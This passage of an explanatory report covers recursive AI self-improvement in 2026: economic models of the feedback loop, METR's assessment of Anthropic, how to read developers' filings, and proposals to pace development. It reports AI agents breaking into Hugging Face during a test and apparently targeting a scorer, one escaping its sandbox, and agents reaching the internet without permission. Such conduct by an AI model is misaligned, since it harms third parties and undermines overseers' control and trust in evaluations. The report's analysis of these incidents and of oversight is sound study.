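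The kelp agent and the hyperagents both pass changes on to their successors. But the kelp agent had no reason to make its successor better at training models. The hyperagents worked within a program whose underlying language model did not improve. None of the five experiments produced a better model that was also better at producing the next one.

A direct test would take fairly little computing time. Researchers could give the same editing task to the original 27-billion-weight Qwen model and to its edited version, then count how often each produces an edit that works. The original had two clear successes in eight sessions. If its true success rate were 25% and the edited version's were 50%, a standard sample-size calculation suggests that about 60 sessions with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fan and colleagues say the sessions behind their largest gains took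 a few hours each on a single graphics chip. A positive result would establish one recursive step, but showing that the steps were growing would take several more rounds.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Hao Wu and colleagues, makes the same distinction, stating that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. It separately assesses whether a system gets better at its task, keeps its other abilities, and gets better at producing updates. It concluded on 30 September, before either of the weight-editing experiments, that reliably accelerating self-improvement had yet to be established. Those experiments don't change that conclusion, because neither tested a second round in which the edited model did the editing.

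Wu and colleagues say the main constraints are the quality of feedback, independent validation and how updates interact. The repair of the damaged Qwen copy shows how updates can interact. The model correctly identified the one faulty part, and its change to that part alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%. But it also altered 19 healthy parts, and with all the changes the copy reached only 33.0%.

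## Could AI research become a loop that speeds itself up?

AI could make research twice as fast and leave it at that speed, or it could keep making research faster. METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic is compatible with either. Only the second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human or computing input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate whether AI development has reached that point. The nine economists concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it appeared to be getting stronger. Their answer depends on a few poorly measured numbers, and plausible changes to them would reverse it.

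### The simplest version of the loop

The economists start from a standard equation for innovation, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Here, A stands for the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. By one simple measure, A grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months.

The growth rate of A depends on two numbers, λ and β. λ measures how much extra research effort helps. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so with λ = 0.5 the rate goes up by 41%. The rate usually less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

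Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software gets more research out of those chips, so assume that research effort grows in proportion to A. The extra effort raises the growth rate by A^λ, while the harder ideas lower it by A^β:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ − β is +0.2, each doubling of A takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. The difference grows quickly, as the table shows for a first doubling that takes one year.

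| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

At +0.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. No real system could do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point. At −0.2, AI still does all the research and improves itself, but ever more slowly, an outcome that Good's 1965 argument did not allow for.

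Full automation is the equation's most important assumption. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, effort could not keep growing in proportion to A. The assumption of fixed computing power is pessimistic because companies keep buying chips, but it is also optimistic because the equation ignores the extra chips that a growing number of AI researchers would need for experiments. λ and β could also change as the software improves.

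In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This shows that β is above zero, but not whether it is larger than λ. Progress would still accelerate if λ were larger.

Historical data can give a rough estimate of their ratio. When progress is steady, the growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the ratio at the boundary of 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and imply acceleration. However, their measure of effort includes computing power for experiments, so the boundary would be higher than 1 for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

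### How strong is the loop today?

AI does not yet do all the research, so the economists use a version of the loop with three links. More research effort makes software more efficient, which makes models more capable, which in turn adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1.

They set the first link at 1, the ratio above. They set the second at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen with computing power. At that value, doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Nobody has measured the third link, so they calculated the strength it would need, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had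 to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

For example, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort roughly doubles. That just offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises by about half, and the next doubling takes longer unless the company adds people or chips.

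The economists roughly estimate the current value at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

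Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI assistance is as useful as having every employee get four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author considered this very unlikely. Smaller gains leave the loop much further from the threshold.

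| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the link must become |
|---|---|---|
| 4x, from Anthropic's staff | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2x, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 1.4x, the bottom of that range | 2.1% | 7 times |

Naam, the critic of AI benchmarks, estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger. The bottom row is within that range. Much of his disagreement with the economists could therefore come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers today.

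The threshold is as uncertain as the productivity gain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the estimate of 9% would already be above it. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort now grows much faster than the economists assumed. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 22%.

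Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the nine economists, call the calculation "very loose" in a METR note. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The paper is dated 15 September, so it doesn't cover METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR had listed no later note on the subject by 22 November. The new data don't clearly change the answer. The most dramatic result is from the informal poll, in which the staff's estimate of their productivity doubled within a few months, to about twelvefold. If that took four months, while Anthropic's version of the index rose at about 29 points a year, estimated productivity grew by about 7% per point over roughly 10 points. Even taking the poll at face value, this is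 below the 15% threshold.

An acceleration factor of 1.9 is compatible with a loop this weak, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff while AI was making its researchers more productive. The economists' test is whether progress would still speed up if the numbers of chips and staff stopped growing.

### Does the loop need a "self"?

Salvaggio objects that recursive self-improvement involves no "self", since a model does not rewrite itself. This is a good objection to the phrase, but none of the three links requires the same system to persist from one round to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as a research arrangement that can include AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

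If the thing that improves is a whole laboratory, any part of it could slow the loop down, including its chips, its data and the people who decide what to try.

### Computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If agents produced a hundred times as many ideas but the company could test only three times as many, most would have to wait to be tested.

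How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. Researchers might choose their experiments better or learn as much from smaller ones. An earlier study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using variation in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but its results were inconclusive.

A laboratory could find out by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. The economists also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the managers expected little from extra researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, experiments would probably be the bottleneck.

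The final training run may be a separate limit. Research led by Hans Gundlach found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

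capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the chips to benefit from the better software.

Gundlach's result could have a less discouraging explanation. Companies have been expanding their training runs for years, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other methods and find them.

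The world's AI computing capacity is still growing fast, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Better models also bring in revenue that helps pay for more chips, which creates a second, slower loop through the economy. But investors rather than customers finance most of the laboratories' spending, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The companies could also "run out of GDP", as the economists put it, if the economy grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments.

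### Judgement and work that is hard to check

Better research judgement would ease the shortage of computing power, because a laboratory that chose its experiments well would need to run fewer of them. Evidence that AI has this judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. They also count Claude's 64% win rate against researchers' decisions as evidence for acceleration, although Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

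AI could speed up research a lot even if people still had to make the decisions that require judgement. By Amdahl's law, if those decisions took up 10% of a project's time, speeding up the rest could make the project up to ten times as fast.

Tasks without checkable answers present a different problem, because reinforcement learning may improve models more slowly where no program can score the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. It warned that tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. (The timing also shows that one technical advance can speed up progress without any loop.)

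This limit might not stop the loop, because much of the work on AI software is easy to check. For example, a researcher can measure whether a new method trains a model faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could produce extraordinary results in mathematics and programming while progress in messier work remained slow. The economists think this is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

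The separation may not last. A narrow system designed only to raise benchmark scores could, for instance, find a way to make models learn from far fewer examples, which might speed up progress in the messier work too.

### Data and diminishing returns

Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may be progress in data. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of it is. If he is right, agents that write better training code could have less effect than agents that produce better training data.

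Companies can improve training data in two main ways. Filtering poor text out of a model's initial training data seems to be a gain that a company can make only once. Companies can keep adding material for later training, such as new tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design it. But producing those tasks in bulk would not be enough, because they also need reliable scoring, as the Hugging Face case showed.

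In the simple equation, β represents the limit set by diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot picks only the low-hanging apples, the harvest rises quickly at first and then stops rising, however many robots the owner buys. Further progress would depend on whether the next model could make improvements that the current one can't.

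METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast over 82 steps, an average gain of about 4% per step. METR then had six AI models start from a version people had already heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 to spend. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the models made only small contributions.

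For comparison, METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, so $10,000 of human work would yield a speed-up of roughly 4%. METR considers this estimate very uncertain. The speedrun code had little waste left to remove, unlike the code that Mythos Preview made 52 times as fast in Anthropic's test.

Uneven ability can also end a burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again reduces the total to 62.5. However good the AI becomes, the total never falls below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary bursts growth spurts, and while one lasts, it could look exactly like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

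### Does any of these limits look close?

METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and found no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its statement covered algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. But METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and that it was "not confident in our current assessment".

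This evidence is useful because METR saw confidential data on several of these inputs, which the economists did not have. It is also hard to weigh because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The published statement does not list research judgement or work that is hard to check among the possible limits. Even without a bottleneck, the loop might not sustain itself. Progress could continue for another year because Anthropic keeps buying chips, even if the loop were too weak to accelerate without more of them.

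METR saw a "significant risk" that further progress could bring even faster acceleration, but warned that it might be missing important bottlenecks. Whitfill and Cunningham had reached a similar position in July. They did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Both claim that the evidence does not exclude such acceleration, which is much weaker than predicting it.

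### Forecasts of automation and of an explosion

Published forecasts differ partly because they are about different events.

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Participants in a METR pilot study | Effective computing power grows three times as fast by 2029: 20% chance (median expert), 8% (median superforecaster) |
| February 2026 | Thomas Kwa of METR | AI research is 99% automated in about 2032 |
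| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | An AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028: 60% chance |
| Autumn 2026 | The writer Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Of the four forecasts, only the METR study's is about acceleration. The other three are about automation, which could happen without causing an explosion if λ is smaller than β.

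The forecasts also rest on different kinds of evidence. Kwa used a simple mathematical model with eight parameters. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, which is risky because that share could grow more slowly once Claude leads the easier tasks. METR's November assessment nevertheless changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

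Estimates of how fast progress could become vary even more. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research has suggested that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a year.

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the first doubling took a year and λ − β were +0.2, the simple equation would produce ten doublings in one year only after software had already improved several thousandfold. Davidson's scenario starts with a much bigger jump, because a company that automates research could suddenly run thousands or millions of AI researchers. He says the biggest innovations today might come from only "double digits" of top human researchers.

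If λ were 0.5, going from 50 such researchers to 500,000 would make progress 100 times as fast, even before the loop added anything. This assumes that the new researchers are as good as the best people and never have to wait for chips. If computing power for experiments is a serious bottleneck, a company could automate all its researchers and get only a small part of that speed-up.

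## How should a developer's claims about its own models be read?

Most of the evidence about self-improvement, and much of the evidence about break-ins, comes from the companies that built the models. They have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, because doing so can attract investors and build support for regulation they favour. They also have reasons to play down a loss of control, because admitting it brings lawsuits and embarrassment. But neither incentive reliably predicts what the companies said in 2026.

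### Do claims of power serve investors?

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the registration statement required to sell shares to the public. Its essay *When AI builds itself* was out by 4 June, when Axios covered it in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Critics were suspicious of the essay. Tom's Hardware reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. One person quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI* saw some marketing in it, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". We can't tell from the timing who is right, because a company that believed everything in the essay would also want investors to hear it.

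Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the first public version of the filing, from 26 October, as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the 10 November version disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing,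 or investors to keep expecting growth.

If the claims were meant to raise Anthropic's share price, it isn't obvious that they worked. At the top of the price range, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion, including roughly $85 billion of new money from the sale. Excluding that money, its valuation would be about $935 billion, slightly below the $965 billion it announced in May. Slower growth in the third quarter may have cancelled out any benefit from the claims.

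The best evidence against simple exaggeration is METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how fast its research was speeding up. Anthropic had an incentive to be cautious about claiming speed in that report, even if it might want to sound fast to investors. Under its safety policy, reaching a factor of 2 brings new duties, including looking for "possibly unconventional" ways to reach unprecedented security, according to Gizmodo's reading in ENTER.CO's *Anthropic*. thezvi also thinks the share filing plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot", the opposite of what one would expect if Anthropic were using fear to sell shares.

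The evidence on regulation is mixed too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an argument between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin over a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have set federal rules for AI developers but overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought it would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a deployment. If he is right, Anthropic was warning about powerful AI while proposing rules that would protect its own releases.

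Amodei replied by listing decisions such as delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced Anthropic into several of them. Costly decisions are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but a sincere company can still measure badly, so they don't make its figures more accurate.

### What did Anthropic tell investors about self-improvement?

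Some outlets reported that Anthropic's 10 November filing said its AI can already improve itself without people. Anthropic's wording, as other outlets quoted it, does not support this.

The passage concerns the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company now calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". ENTER.CO describes it as a doubling of the baseline rate of improvement, with the increase plausibly attributable to AI. A laboratory could reach it while people still direct all of the research. Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it might meet this definition imminently. It based this on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models, rather than on its current ones.

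According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on Gizmodo, Anthropic went further in the version of 10 November and indicated that the threshold should be considered already reached. This would answer the question that Sam McCandlish left open in his reply to METR. But the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or anticipates* a doubling, so even this version doesn't establish that the doubling has happened. Playtech also notes that there is no evidence that any system at Anthropic improves itself autonomously.

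The statements in the filing vary widely in what they commit Anthropic to. The wording below is from the 2 November version, as Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) and ENTER.CO give it in Spanish.

| Statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September | Past fact |
| Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level | Past fact |
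| Anthropic once failed to notice, or to appreciate, a significant acceleration until after it had happened | Past fact |
| Anthropic may imminently meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress | Estimate, partly about future models |
| Using AI to build more capable AI could create a considerable safety risk | Risk |
| Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive models *safely* without meaningful human oversight, if that becomes possible | Expectation about something that is not yet possible |

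The last row contradicts the reports most directly, because a company whose AI could already build its successors alone would have no reason to write "if that becomes possible".

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to get its past facts right, and makes the 90% figure more trustworthy than the same figure in a blog post.

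An estimate is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion that investors would need. Companies also have to disclose material risks, and they get into more trouble for omitting a risk than for listing an unlikely one, so a risk's inclusion in the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks it is likely.

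However, US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something *may* happen when it already has. So if Anthropic had concluded by 10 November that it had met its threshold, it had a legal reason to say so, whether or not its models had changed since 2 November.

The change could also have other causes. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks. Companies often revise their filings in response, but they also revise them for their own reasons. SEC staff don't test a company's claims scientifically or rerun its experiments.

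The law also cannot make an accurate figure informative. In June Anthropic said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while the filing's figure of 45 is an average. A few engineers who run many agents can raise an average far above what is typical. If nine engineers out of ten produced 8 times as much as before and the tenth 378 times as much, the average would be 45. Some of the difference may also reflect real growth between the second and third quarters. Either way, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is a much better guide to progress.

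### Do companies hide losses of control?

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, OpenAI publicly reported at most about a third of them.

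No court has tested these allegations. Besides attacks, the complaint describes agents reaching the internet during tests and misusing shared software services, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. The state's descriptions also vary. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack one of "at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds more serious than losing control of an agent during a test.

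The comparison between 27 and 80 also depends on how each side counted. OpenAI's probing of its own package server from May to July could be counted as one long incident or a dozen short ones. If OpenAI grouped events in its public reports but listed them separately for investigators, that would explain part of the gap. A list of the incidents, with dates and what each agent reached, would show whether it did.

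California says OpenAI hasn't provided the details. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's response included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

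OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed out that OpenAI had published a technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. The first point is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins too. But other companies' incidents don't answer the allegation that OpenAI failed to disclose some of its own.

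The wiki episode is stronger evidence of under-reporting because it doesn't depend on the complaint. OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks, and the public learned of it in September from outside researchers. OpenAI said it had filed the behaviour under research rather than security. That suggests how a company could undercount incidents without anyone deciding to conceal them, because the people who decide what to disclose may never see what the researchers found. The RubyGems activity also began in May and became public in September, but it isn't clear when OpenAI first recognised it. Bonta's office also alleges unauthorised access to government databases that hold sensitive health information.

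OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack much faster, one day after its staff made the connection. But Hugging Face's investigators already had the address of OpenAI's package server, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement private for long.

Anthropic's disclosures in July are a better test of whether a company will report an embarrassing incident that nobody else has noticed, and they show that fear of embarrassment doesn't always stop a company from doing so. But OpenAI's announcement earlier that month may have made it riskier for Anthropic to stay silent, because other companies were likely to check their own records.

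Companies can also admit an incident but choose a convenient explanation for it. Calvin cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Blaming a misconfiguration was less damaging for a company that sells the model, because a misconfiguration is easier to fix than a tendency in the model.

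An admission can also make a developer's models sound impressive. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The evidence partly supports both accounts, because the agents found previously unknown flaws and OpenAI's staff let an earlier run continue after an alert.

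California needs to show that OpenAI was at fault, so its complaint will present the evidence in the way that helps its case. But the state also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

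An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than any fines, which are unlikely to be its main worry. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation it proves. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, but it could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

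### What can outsiders see?

An outside check is only as good as the records behind it. The main checks of 2026 covered different parts of the evidence.

| Who checked | What they could see | What they could not see | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | Its own logs and records from the agents' launchpad | The agents' reasoning | Hugging Face |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI's systems, except through data it supplied | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
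| METR at Anthropic | Scores of unreleased models, computing records and staff interviews | Material that Anthropic withheld | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| AISI | Logs of its own tests | How the developers trained the models | AISI |
| A California court | Records it orders OpenAI to produce | Matters outside the dispute | The court, which can keep some records sealed |

A victim's logs are the best evidence of what an attacker did to the victim's systems, and the attacker's owner can't edit them. Hugging Face's technical reconstruction found that the agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Logs are much weaker evidence of motive. Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents were looking for test materials and solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were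 mainly interested in the scorer.

Invited investigators can therefore answer questions that a victim can't, but the company decides whether to invite them. People disagree about how independent such investigations are. Salvaggio, for example, describes METR as having close ties to the industry and calls its Anthropic study "commissioned by Anthropic". METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

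Anthropic paid no fee, so "commissioned" is misleading if it suggests one. The word may mean only that a company arranged the work. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had commissioned an independent report on the Hugging Face attack, apparently the one by Wijk and colleagues, who also took no payment.

Salvaggio's broader concern is reasonable, because METR needs the companies' cooperation. In October METR's website listed 22 assessments and labelled 19 of them partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The weights of Claude and GPT-6 Astra aren't publicly available. A reviewer that a company could shut out has some reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR has still published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed, as it did with the August risk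 report.

AISI, a government institute, has more control over its evidence because it designs its own tests and can repeat them. It also published an account of its mistakes. But it can't tell from those tests how often agents misbehave inside OpenAI, and it still needs developers to provide models before release.

A court is the only body in the table that can force a company to hand over records it wants to withhold. Lawyers can also question staff under oath. The lawsuit could therefore reveal what the 80 incidents were, although it could take years or end in a settlement that leaves the question open. The complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox during training, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI's records should show whether that is true.

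### Questions to ask about a report

Five questions help separate what a report has established from what its headline suggests. The table applies them to IBTimes UK's headline about "rogue" agents that hacked Hugging Face "in One of 80 Alleged Security Incidents", and to a summary by the US radio programme Marketplace. Marketplace reported Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and linked this to warnings about AI that "sort of builds itself".

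| Question | The hacking headline | The self-improvement summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records, and who else has seen them? | Hugging Face and OpenAI both have records of the attack. Only OpenAI is known to have a full list of the 80 incidents. | Anthropic holds them. METR saw many of them, but the public saw few. |
| What does the number count? | Losses of control during testing, without a published definition | Points on a capability index, mostly from tasks a computer can grade |
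| What did people decide, and what did the models decide? | People set the test and reduced the safeguards. The agents chose Hugging Face. | People directed the research. Models did a growing part of it. |
| Who benefits if readers believe it? | California, which is suing. "Rogue" may also make OpenAI's models sound more powerful. | Anthropic, which is selling shares, though the finding also brings duties under its safety policy |
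| Does the evidence reach the strongest word? | It supports "hacked". "Rogue" fits only in the sense of acting without permission. | It supports "twice as fast", with wide uncertainty. It does not support "builds itself". |

A more accurate headline for the hacking report would be "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and California alleges more than 80 losses of control". For the self-improvement report, it would be "Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on gradable tasks, probably because AI is helping its researchers".

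## Do these reports support slowing AI development?

These reports support part of the case for slowing AI development. The break-ins are strong evidence that developers need better containment, monitoring and disclosure. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports limits on how quickly developers use AI to build more AI. But a general slowdown would help only if companies used the extra time for safety work and their rivals slowed down too. The evidence on those two points is much weaker.

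### What AI staff and executives asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing development later but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, did not ask for a stop or a pause.

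Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons, AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
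2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's concerns, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face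 ran on a model OpenAI had not released, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A regulator could block the release of a model it considered too dangerous.

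A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's speed limit instead concerns how fast companies develop AI.

### What the companies and the government did

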